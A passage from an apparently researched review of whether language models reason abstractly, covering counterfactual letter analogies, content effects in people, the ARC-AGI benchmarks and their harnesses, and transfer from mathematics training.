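The obvious weakness of letter-string problems is that the alphabet must be among the most common sequences in English text. Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, replaced it with a scrambled alphabet beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, which they printed at the top of each problem. They also widened the step from one letter to two. If x y l k changes to x y l b, then t n j r should change to t n j a, because a comes two places after r in the new order.

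GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six rules. It matched its earlier performance only on removing a repeated letter and sorting, where every letter of the answer is already in the question. The 121 University of Washington students who tried the same problems did about as well on them as on the originals. Hodel and West used the students' scores to show that the changes had not made the puzzles much harder, not as a standard for GPT-3 to meet. They note that adults would beat children on these puzzles, and nobody would conclude that children cannot reason.

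Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on milder and more varied changes. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On simple problems, people stayed accurate while the models' accuracy fell sharply. On the most complex problems, both did badly even before the changes, so their accuracy had less room to fall. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives average scores from a round of these tests with 136 people. People scored 75.3%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%.

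Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit matrices. When they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to another cell, the models did much worse, but people did as well as before. This suggests that the models were relying on the layout, perhaps because a blank at the end turns the puzzle into a task of continuing text. But swapping the digits for other symbols made little difference to either models or people. That result supports Webb and colleagues, since a model that recognises a pattern in unfamiliar symbols is not relying on knowledge of numbers.

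### A reply about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, answered that problems using a scrambled alphabet test counting as well as analogy. To find the letter two places after r, the solver has to keep track of positions in an arbitrary list, and language models of the time were known to be bad at counting. On this account, the models' failures reflected poor counting rather than a lack of competence at analogy.

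They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, GPT-4 used code to look up each letter's position, then worked out the rule from the positions. It did about as well as people recruited online, and much better than it did without code. It also did about as well with code on a new scrambled alphabet, which makes it unlikely that the model had seen the problems before. Its failures on one task support the argument about counting particularly well. When the task was to extend a sequence by a letter two places on, GPT-4 didn't run code on nine of the ten problems and got all nine wrong. It ran code on the tenth and got it right.

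The comparison is flawed, however, because Webb and colleagues told the model without code to give only its answer, while the model with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra reasoning. Doing about as well as people was also a modest standard, since GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems at a spacing of one letter and 30 of 60 at two. People also did worse at the wider spacing, unlike the students in Hodel and West's experiment.

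These puzzles are hard to score because many have more than one defensible answer. For example, if a d c b e changes to a b c d e, the intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Given m j k l i, a solver who sorts will answer i j k l m, and one who swaps will answer m l k j i. Webb and colleagues found that 46% of the wrong answers from GPT-4 with code followed a valid but unintended rule, compared with 39% of people's wrong answers in Lewis and Mitchell's data. A wrong answer can therefore come from sound reasoning, just as a right one can come from a shortcut. Grid puzzles have the same problem, and researchers have asked models to state the rule they used to solve them.

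### Children and secret codes

The argument about counting would be stronger if models that could find the next letter could also solve the analogies. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on this in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* They gave 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models the same five simple letter-string puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a made-up alphabet of keyboard symbols. The experimenters told the children that the unfamiliar characters were a secret code.

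| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models beat the children in the Latin alphabet. All four did worse than the children with symbols, where the children's performance didn't decline at all. GPT-4o would have ranked close to the adults if the test had used only Latin letters.

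Separately, the models were tested on naming the letters or symbols before and after a given one. Claude 3.5 did this well in all three alphabets, yet its analogies still got worse, so trouble finding neighbours can't fully explain Claude's results. It may fully explain Llama's, since Llama had trouble with both tasks in symbols. Stevenson and colleagues also put the models at a disadvantage by capping their answers at ten tokens, which left no room to work anything out, while the children could take their time.

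By the end of 2024, critics had shown that GPT-3, unlike people, depended heavily on the ordinary alphabet to solve letter analogies. This was enough to refute the claim that GPT-3 had a very general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues had shown that a later model could find and apply the rules in an alphabet it had never seen if it had help keeping track of positions. These findings are compatible. Much of the dispute came from treating an average score in one format as settling whether models can reason by analogy at all.

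### Which gaps have closed

The numbers above are out of date, as are GPT-3 and the first GPT-4. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (November 2026) ran Webb and colleagues' scrambled-alphabet test on five newer models, with 600 problems at each spacing.

| Model | Spacing of one letter | Spacing of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
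| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People averaged 51.5% at the wider spacing in the earlier study. Long and colleagues did not test the models on the ordinary alphabet, but a model that scores 97% or more could do at most three points better on it. The gap that started the dispute has closed for GPT-5.4, but probably not for GLM-5.3.

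Some of the weaker scores may understate the models' abilities. Long and colleagues ran every model except GPT-5.4 only at its default setting, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% at a spacing of one at low effort. Much of the loss also came from one rule, correcting a letter that is out of place, on which Qwen3.8 scored 3% at the wider spacing. GPT-4 with code had failed all 20 of its problems with that rule, but 16 of its answers followed another valid rule. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer, so they would have marked such answers wrong.

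The high scores also call for caution, because all the problems used a single scrambled alphabet and the test had been public for some time. Developers may have unintentionally trained on it or on similar puzzles. A counterfactual task can distinguish applying a rule from repeating a familiar pattern only while the altered conditions are rare in the training data, and they become less rare as researchers discuss the test and publish its answers. Repeating the test with a newly scrambled alphabet would be an easy way to check whether the high scores depend on familiarity with the original one.

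Nobody appears to have rerun all 11 tasks from Wu and colleagues on current models, so it is unclear how many of those gaps remain. Newer tests of the same kind show large differences between models. In *A2RBench*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate puzzles in which a solver sees a few inputs and outputs, infers the rule and applies it to a new input. Each rule is a short computer program, and a second program must be able to undo it, which filters out faulty puzzles. One rule moves each item in a list to a new position by multiplying its current position by a fixed number. For puzzles whose rules do not depend on what the symbols mean, Ma and colleagues then replaced every symbol with another, for example 0 with a and 1 with b.

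GPT-5's score fell from 41.3% with the original symbols to 23.6% with the new ones. This is a drop of 17.7 percentage points, which Ma and colleagues report as 17.7%, and it amounts to about 43% of the original score. Its successor GPT-5.2 lost 4.0 points, Gemini 3 Pro 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1.7. GPT-5 ranked first of 14 models with the original symbols but fourth with the new ones, behind those three models. Someone who used the original scores to judge which model was best at finding rules would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.

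None of these models did well in absolute terms. On a representative subset, the best model scored 39.8% and people scored 68.5%. A small drop in score when the symbols change therefore does not show that a model reasons well. Qwen3-14B's score did not drop at all, but it had solved only about 17% of the puzzles to begin with.

*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) gave four models a code in which words stood for digits and signs, and then a sum to solve in that code. Some of the sums also read as ordinary questions. For example, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =. The right answer is 40896, but a model misled by the words would answer Paris. When the code words were meaningless strings of letters, all four models scored between 94% and 100%. When the words formed a question with a one-word answer, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1 dropped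 to 40%, DeepSeek's V3 to 88% and OpenAI's o1 to 94%.

De Leeuw and colleagues take this as evidence that language models have no genuine reasoning ability. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with o1's scores, which were 94% at the last level and 100% at every other. The experiment also used only five sums, repeated ten times each, so one confusing sentence could account for a fifth of a model's score. And a prompt that includes the words "answer in one word" comes close to giving the model a second instruction, a problem De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge. Their results do show that the meaning of irrelevant words can cause errors in addition even when the model has recognised that it should add. GPT-4o never answered the question in place of the sum, but it got more of the sums wrong.

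Training a model specifically to reason does not necessarily remove the problem. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), which examines small models trained by reinforcement learning, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.8% on ordinary problems but 41.2% on problems with rules contrary to fact, and one with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and GPT-5.4's results suggest that scale and longer reasoning help, at least with alphabets.

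### People lean on familiar content too

A drop on altered problems is not enough to show that a system does not reason, because people's logic also depends on what a problem is about. Psychologists have known this since the 1960s and call it a content effect. In Peter Wason's card task, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a vowel must have an even number on its back. The visible faces are A, K, 4 and 7, and people must pick the cards that could break the rule. The answer is A and 7, but most people get it wrong, often by choosing 4. Most people succeed at a version with the same logical form, in which the cards describe customers in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age.

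Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite a simpler case. People who can correctly explain what makes a number even sometimes classify 798 as odd, and many who get it right say it is less even than 400.

Their own study compared 142 people with 46 language models on short everyday scenes. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant chooses whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. Colder is correct, and 79% of the people chose it. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% did. The stew is also on the table, so the stove can't heat it, but people associate stew with stoves. People averaged 71% across the whole test, and the models tended to make mistakes on the same scenes as people did. Carelessness does not explain the human errors, because a second group of 70 people often repeated their mistakes when they saw the same item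 again.

Some of these people may have been reading sensibly. Writers usually mention a stove for a reason, so a reader may assume that the stew was on it. But a reader who assumes this is letting familiar content override the literal text, which is what critics accuse models of doing.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on pattern matching. They also examined the models' internal workings, but that evidence needs separate treatment. The similar errors are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they seem, because the models learned from text that people wrote and could have absorbed human habits of thought from it. The strongest models also fit the conclusion less well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the people, and their answers were less like people's.

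People show content effects too, so errors caused by irrelevant details don't prove that a system isn't reasoning. But this doesn't make people and models equivalent. When secret symbols replaced letters, eight-year-olds did just as well, while GPT-4o lost nearly half its score. Content affects people's performance in some tasks but not others, so a comparison with models has to use the same task for both.

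### What a drop shows

Suppose two models both score 100% on addition in base 10 and 40% in base 9. The first has a general method that gets 40% of sums right in any base, plus a flawless special method for base 10. The second has a flawless general method but mistakenly uses base-10 rules on 60% of base-9 sums. Only the second has mastered addition in general. The size of the drop in score shows how much of the performance depended on familiar conditions, but not whether the general skill is weak or just applied unreliably.

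Giving a model worked examples can help show whether it relies on a shortcut. When Wu and colleagues put 16 in the prompt, GPT-4's score on base-9 addition rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Sixteen examples cannot supply the answers to a thousand different sums, so GPT-4 must have had, or quickly acquired, a method that works outside base 10. With the same help it scored 99.9% in base 10, so some of the gap between the two bases remained.

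A partial drop like this suggests that the model was neither applying one abstract rule everywhere nor only reciting. With one rule, it should not have dropped so far on a task of similar difficulty, and if it only recited, it should have done as badly in base 9 as Claude 1.3 did. Wu and colleagues therefore place reasoning and reciting on a continuum, rejecting the choice in their title. Models that did better on the usual tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones, so ordinary scores are some evidence of general skill. But they overstate it, by an amount that varies by task and model.

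## Do high scores on abstract puzzles show abstract reasoning?

A scrambled alphabet stops being unfamiliar once developers train models on it. François Chollet tried to avoid this problem with hundreds of small puzzles, each with its own rule. He published them in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, together with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since released ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The leading AI companies report their scores on these tests as a sign of how well their models reason.

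### Puzzles meant to resist preparation

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

Here is an invented puzzle in the same format, with grids of a single row:

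| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example | red, red, orange, yellow, yellow | orange |
| Example | blue, grey, cyan | grey |
| Test | cyan, red, grey | ? |

In both examples the output is the colour of the middle cell, so the answer is red. People see the puzzles as coloured squares, but language models usually receive them as digits, with one digit for each colour. The examples become 2 2 7 4 4 → 7 and 1 5 8 → 5, and the test row becomes 8 2 5.

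Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that it "should not be possible to prepare for any of the tasks in ...". People wrote every puzzle, and each has a different logic, so remembering the answer to one doesn't help with the next. Each puzzle also comes with only a handful of examples, too few for the usual statistical learning from huge amounts of data. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple counting, basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together, which children usually acquire before the age of four. Official scores come from puzzles that the organisers keep private. In terms of the likelihood ratio, Chollet wanted a narrow system to be very unlikely to succeed.

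Language models scored poorly on the ARC puzzles for several years. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), says scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI had trained the preview on the public ARC puzzles, and it released a different version of o3 the following April.

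ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format of the original benchmark. Its puzzles combine several steps or rules, and people take about 300 seconds to solve each, instead of 30. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* treats o3's score as evidence against very near-term artificial general intelligence. Part of the fall from 87.5% on the original benchmark may come from comparing two versions of o3 that used very different amounts of computation, but a model that had learned to find abstract rules in grids should have kept more of its score when the rules got longer.

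Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose too. Chollet and colleagues report 31% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, and 54% when the company Poetiq added software that made the model refine its answers repeatedly. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams in the foundation's annual contest passed 85% on the private puzzles in December 2026. The best team scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

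Some much smaller systems also do surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where it beat o3. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters, starts each puzzle with random values and learns from that puzzle alone, yet it solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC is an impressive learner by Chollet's definition because it gets this far with so little training data, but it learns only to solve grid puzzles. Chess had already shown that people underestimate narrow systems, and these results show that a narrow system can get a moderately good ARC score.

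### Asking models for the rule

A correct grid doesn't show which rule the solver used, so Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state a rule along with each answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC format built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, or 480 test grids in all. The models received the grids as digits or as images, with and without the ability to run Python code. The researchers compared the models' answers and rules with those an earlier study had collected from people online.

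The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. They classified a rule as intended if it captured the puzzle designers' idea, unintended if it fitted all the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit the examples. One person classified each rule, another checked the decision, and the team discussed disagreements. To test the method, four people independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs agreed about 85% of the time on average.

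One of the real puzzles resembles the invented one above. A person's rule for it was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them in ascending order, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. Claude's rule also fits both invented examples. In 2 2 7 4 4 only the 7 appears once, and in 1 5 8 every digit appears once and the second smallest is 5. But for the test row, 8 2 5, Claude's rule gives 5, which is grey, while the middle cell is 2, which is red. On the real test grid the two rules gave the same answer, so Claude's answer was marked correct.

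Another puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects from a picture. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule also fitted the examples, but it produced the wrong grid.

The table gives the results when the models received digits and could run code. The last column covers only the items that the solver got right.

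| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% |
| People | 73% | 7% |

o3 got slightly more grids right than people did, but far more of its correct grids than theirs came from rules that missed the idea the puzzle was testing. The models' rules also referred more often to cells, rows and numbers, and less often to objects and shapes, than people's rules did.

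Beger and colleagues' results suggest that the distinction between intended and unintended rules matters. o3 produced the right grid about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. The unintended rules behaved like shortcuts, so the distinction does not seem merely to penalize models for thinking differently from people, even though an unintended rule fits everything the solver has seen.

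With images, the scores instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of the items but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misread the size of the grid or the position of an object, and about half of o3's answers contained such an error.

Even formatting errors can make a model seem less able than it is. Without code, Claude scored 60.2% on the digit version under the official rules, which reject a correct grid if the model writes it in the wrong format. Accepting those grids would have raised its score to 72.5%.

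The comparison with people is weaker than it looks in the table, because people saw images and the models saw digits. A solver who sees digits might reasonably wonder whether their order matters, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues answer that they are challenging the habit of treating high scores on digits as proof of humanlike abstraction, and their evidence is enough to support that challenge.

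The record of people's rules is also incomplete. The earlier study didn't collect rules for wrong answers, and about 19% of the rules for right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. The 7% figure counts none of that 19% as unintended or incorrect. If all of them were, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, because only 9% of the rules that the researchers could classify were unintended or incorrect, but the true gap between people and models could be somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

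In the text condition, o3's stated rule matched its grid in 98% of the cases that the researchers could judge. That makes the rules useful evidence, but a model could still state a rule that it didn't use to produce the grid. The rules also varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran a subset of 48 items three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times for only a little over half of them. The overall proportions barely changed, but "o3 uses shortcuts on this puzzle" would be too strong a claim about any single puzzle.

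All three models date from 2025, and the researchers didn't run them at their highest reasoning settings. They also ran a small test on a later model, GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits in the ARC puzzles with symbols such as ! and &. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Like the results on Ma and colleagues' altered puzzles, the drop suggests some reliance on familiar symbols, though a language model may also split strings of punctuation into tokens less cleanly than digits.

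### Overfitting to a domain

Overfitting usually means that a model has learned its training examples in too much detail and does badly on new ones. Private test puzzles expose this because the model can't have memorised them. In section 4.1 of their report, Chollet and colleagues describe another kind of overfitting that private puzzles don't expose. If the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model that has practised on enough similar puzzles can do well on the private set without much general ability.

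In a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet in its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and later called 6 magenta. ARC puzzles use these same colours for those digits. The model could not have learned this from the prompt, so its training data must have contained a good deal of ARC material.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could deliberately produce this sort of overfitting. A model generates new puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times would cover the possible puzzles so densely that an unseen puzzle would rarely require new reasoning.

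The colour names show that Gemini 3 had learned the format, but not how much this helped it. Chollet and colleagues say that they cannot measure the effect, or tell whether developers trained on ARC by accident or on purpose. The test with symbols gives a rough estimate for GPT-5.2, but probably captures only part of the advantage, because a model trained on thousands of puzzles about mirroring, filling and counting shapes would keep most of that benefit when symbols such as & replace numbers such as 2.

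Chollet and colleagues conclude more broadly that models reason well only where their training covers the subject and a program can check the answers. They say human reasoning, by contrast, "is not similarly bound to knowledge". This overstates the difference, because most people fail Wason's card task when it uses letters and numbers but pass when it uses beer and ages, so their reasoning also depends on what they know. But a person can solve ARC puzzles on first seeing them, and nobody knows how well the 2025 models would have done without practice.

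### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the static puzzles with short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also made the private games different from the 25 public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less.

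The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people typically complete a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, then

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that needs 100 actions where people need 10 gets 1%, and one that needs twice as many as people gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and levels that the model doesn't complete count as zero. The squaring makes trying things at random nearly worthless. It also means that a low score can hide real progress, because a model that finished every level with three times the human number of actions would score only 11%.

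The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten testers completed each game. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so a perfect score is well above what an ordinary person achieves.

At launch, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%, although it solves analogies in a scrambled alphabet almost perfectly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a simpler system scored 12.58% in a 2025 trial contest with different games. That system was a small network that learned which actions would change the picture and searched for a winning combination without any general knowledge.

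### The model and its harness

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that the official harness caused much of its models' trouble with the games. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use during a test. The official one discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest parts. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, a technique called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

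The effect was just as striking for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on 55 games that the foundation keeps off the public web. One set of scores comes from the standard harness, in which the model chooses what notes to carry forward, and the other from an adapter that uses OpenAI's own way of preserving reasoning and summarising.

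| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did without the adapter at maximum effort, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The article also corrects a comparison that TNW itself had published. Many reports had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the older model's score came from the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

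TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. Keeping its reasoning and using compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to only 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games. Another model scored 99.9% with the same harness, so the harness can't fully explain that score.

Astra's score on the standard harness is better for ranking it against other companies' models, because the harness gives every model the same conditions. Its score with the adapter is probably a fairer measure of what Astra can do. A person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and taking that memory away from a model makes the test harder in a way that has little to do with finding rules. The adapter also contains no information about the games, and OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products.

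Other harnesses include much more human thinking about the problem. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan moves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99% on the public games this way, without any change to the models. Opus played every game first, Fable replayed those on which Opus scored below 80, and the researchers kept the better result. The foundation ignores scores on the public games when it ranks models, because anyone can study those games beforehand. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying moves that people had made.

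A harness built by hand for some games may not help with others. Researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on others. On a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with and without it. The foundation concludes from the first result that models are not limited by how well they perceive the grid, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning in these games. The first result shows only that perception was good enough for that game.

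The winning entries in the 2026 contest also depended on a lot of engineering. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 using an open model on limited hardware with no internet access. The system uses short bursts of moves to test guesses about a game, and it records in files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices. The score is good evidence about the system, but the people who wrote its procedure for testing guesses deserve some of the credit for its reasoning.

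### Fewer moves than people

Astra's most telling result is how few actions it needed. At maximum effort with OpenAI's adapter, it used fewer actions than the median for people who completed the level on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that a model might solve the games but would need far more exploration than a person, and it now acknowledges that this was wrong.

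Astra also kept notes in its own shorthand. In one game it recorded the lengths of several mechanisms and planned a series of changes to them, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". These notes suggest that it had found the parts of the game that mattered and was reasoning about them, though the caution about o3's stated rules applies here too.

The low number of moves, the unfamiliar games and the lack of instructions together make this much better evidence of abstract reasoning than o3's score on ARC-AGI-1. A system that only searched at random would use too many moves, and one that had memorised the public games would know little about the private ones. The remaining doubt is about practice, because a developer could train a model on large numbers of invented games in the same style, which the foundation lists among the ways to inflate a score. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*,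 called it "disappointing" that so little was known about how the system works. He found Astra's models of the games impressive, and said the main open question was how robust the ability is.

Counting actions also leaves out the cost of thinking. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a small bonus for success. Astra needed less experience of a game than people did but used far more resources to learn from it.

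In November 2026 a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first to reach 100%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the score along with users' complaints about the model's failures. Faisal notes that this model also used an adapter.

### Have the makers moved the goalposts?

ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is an AGI, for two main reasons. The games' narrow format, with fixed rules and definite goals, leaves out much of the complexity of the real world. And no single set of games could establish AGI as ARC Prize defines it, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

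Although the makers of the ARC tests announce that a harder one is needed each time models master one, the record mostly shows that they have not changed their standards after the fact. When o3 did so well in December 2024, Chollet was already predicting that ARC-AGI-2 might cut its score to under 30%, as Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reported at the time. o3 went on to score 3%. ARC Prize's paper on ARC-AGI-3 defined beating the test as matching human efficiency on private games, and ARC Prize accepts that Astra did so. It also says that it made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. ARC Prize did change one rule in the models' favour. In March it said that its official scores would use no special harness, but since September it has also reported results with the companies' adapters.

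The objection about narrow format is also sound. All the games share a format, a small set of controls and a way of winning, so they make up one domain. Astra's score is strong evidence that it can find and apply abstract rules in unfamiliar games of this sort. Showing that it can do the same with a legal dispute or a failed experiment, where nobody can define the winning state in advance, would require tests in those domains.

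The makers have weaker grounds for treating each new gap as a measure of how far AI still has to go. They look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and keep the ones they find, so a near-zero score at launch is partly a result of that search. A company that tries its model in ten domains and announces the best result is selecting in the opposite direction. The low score does show a gap that a system with fully general intelligence would not have, but it doesn't show how large or important the gap is. Someone could just as easily collect tasks that are easy for models and hard for people.

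Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that test, how long each version of ARC lasts is more informative than any one score. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 less than two, while Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3 in under six months. Some of the acceleration may come from developers aiming at ARC, and a benchmark that nobody had heard of might last longer. It is also hard to show that creating such tasks is impossible, because a failure to find them might only mean that the designers had run out of ideas. The test would be easier to apply if ARC Prize said beforehand who would have to search for such tasks, and for how long without success, before it accepted that the gap had closed.

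## Does training in one domain improve reasoning in others?

GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC games is hard to interpret because outsiders don't know what it was trained on. Training experiments avoid this problem. Researchers give copies of one model extra training in a single domain, then test them in other domains as well. The copies and the original share the same earlier training, so any difference between a copy and the original must come from the extra training. If training in mathematics makes a model better at logic puzzles, the model has learned something from mathematics that logic puzzles also need.

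Testing whether training in one domain improves reasoning in another requires training a model on the first and measuring how its performance on the second changes. High scores from a finished model in both mathematics and law don't show this, because the model may have trained on both.

### Two ways to teach mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with more than 20 finished models that anyone can download. They used four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning (such as programming, science and planning) and four that need little reasoning (such as following instructions). For each group of tests $g$, they averaged the model's proportional gains over its base model, the version before the extra training:

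$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b} \frac{\text{new score}_b - \text{base score}_b}{\text{base score}_b}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of tests in the group and $b$ indexes them. Their transferability index is the gain in another group divided by the gain in mathematics, times 100. For a model that improved at mathematics, an index of 50 means it improved half as much in the other group, and a negative index means it got worse there.

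Models trained by reinforcement learning had consistently higher indices than models trained by supervised fine-tuning. The two groups also differed in other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. They fine-tuned some copies to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. They trained another by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its own solutions reached the right final answer. The table gives average scores and, for fine-tuning, uses the copy that did better at mathematics.

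| Tests | Base model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% where the table has 51.0%, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.)

Fine-tuning lowered scores most on the tests that need little reasoning. On an instruction-following test, the fine-tuned copy's score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the other copy scored 70.0%.

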